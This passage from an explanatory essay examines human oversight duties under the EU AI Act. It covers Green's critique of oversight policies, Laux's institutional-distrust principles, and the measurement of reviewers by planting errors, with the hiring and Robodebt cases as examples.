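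Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to monitor the systems according to the provider's instructions. If deployers have reason to think that a system presents a risk, they must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime, which is known as post-market monitoring. Deployers can supply some of those data, so the provider may learn little about a decline that the deployer hasn't measured.

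These duties don't apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

Article 14 doesn't set a minimum hit rate. Sterz and colleagues criticise its list for mixing concrete items, such as a stop button, with vague ones, such as understanding the system's limits. They also note that the list includes interpreting outputs but not understanding inputs. In the hiring example, the problem starts with a poor recording, which is an input.

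The Act gives even less help with unfair outputs. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, note that its binding part never defines fairness, although a recital in the preamble links fairness to equal access and the absence of discriminatory effects. They conclude that the Act only partly supports using human oversight to achieve fairness, in part because it lacks rules on oversight by organisations. The employer therefore has to choose the fairness standard.

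Technical standards may fill some of these gaps. Langer and colleagues also ask how often to repeat an empirical test of overseers, for example after an update or a change of staff. Planting errors would partly answer that question by testing reviewers continuously.

### Does required oversight protect flawed systems?

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies and concluded that they can do harm. His argument has four steps:

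1. The policies assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively.
2. The evidence suggests that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them.
3. The policies therefore make faulty and controversial algorithms seem acceptable without fixing them, and help vendors and agencies avoid responsibility for harm.
4. Governments should rely on institutional oversight instead. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm and give evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the plan before the agency could go ahead.

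Article 14 of the AI Act requires oversight to be effective rather than assuming that it is. This is a weak objection to the first step as long as nobody tests whether overseers meet the requirement.

Sterz and colleagues respond to the second step that the evidence is mixed. They cite studies in which people did identify a system's errors, including the one on the call workers in Allegheny County. This is a good reply about single outputs but a weaker one about noticing a decline, because the workers may not have known that the tool was broken even though they corrected many of its wrong scores.

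The third step depends on whether human oversight makes people more comfortable with a system. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023) cites research in which people initially trusted an AI system more when they heard that a human was involved. EDPS describes a case where such trust was misplaced, Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019. A program compared tax and welfare records and sent people debt notices. Employees were supposed to review the notices, but many let them through without a proper check, under targets that rewarded volume over accuracy.

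If an agency measures H and finds that its reviewers catch only 20% of planted errors, it can't credibly claim that they keep the public safe. But Green's objection also covers systems that nobody should use, and measurement doesn't help with those. The EDPS says that employers should reject emotion recognition in recruitment outright. Even if a reviewer caught every case in which such a system mistook nervousness for anger, it would still be wrong to choose employees by their facial expressions.

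Laux accepts the fourth step and develops it into six principles, based on the idea that democracies earn trust by preparing for officials to fail. For example, he recommends that overseers serve limited terms, that several people make decisions together, and that people affected can go to court. He designed the principles mainly for public institutions and acknowledges that they wouldn't make AI systems risk-free.

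Institutional oversight still needs the monitoring scheme, because an agency that has to prove its reviewers are effective needs to know their H and F. The approval should also expire after a set time, since both the system and its reviewers may get worse after the public has agreed to the plan.
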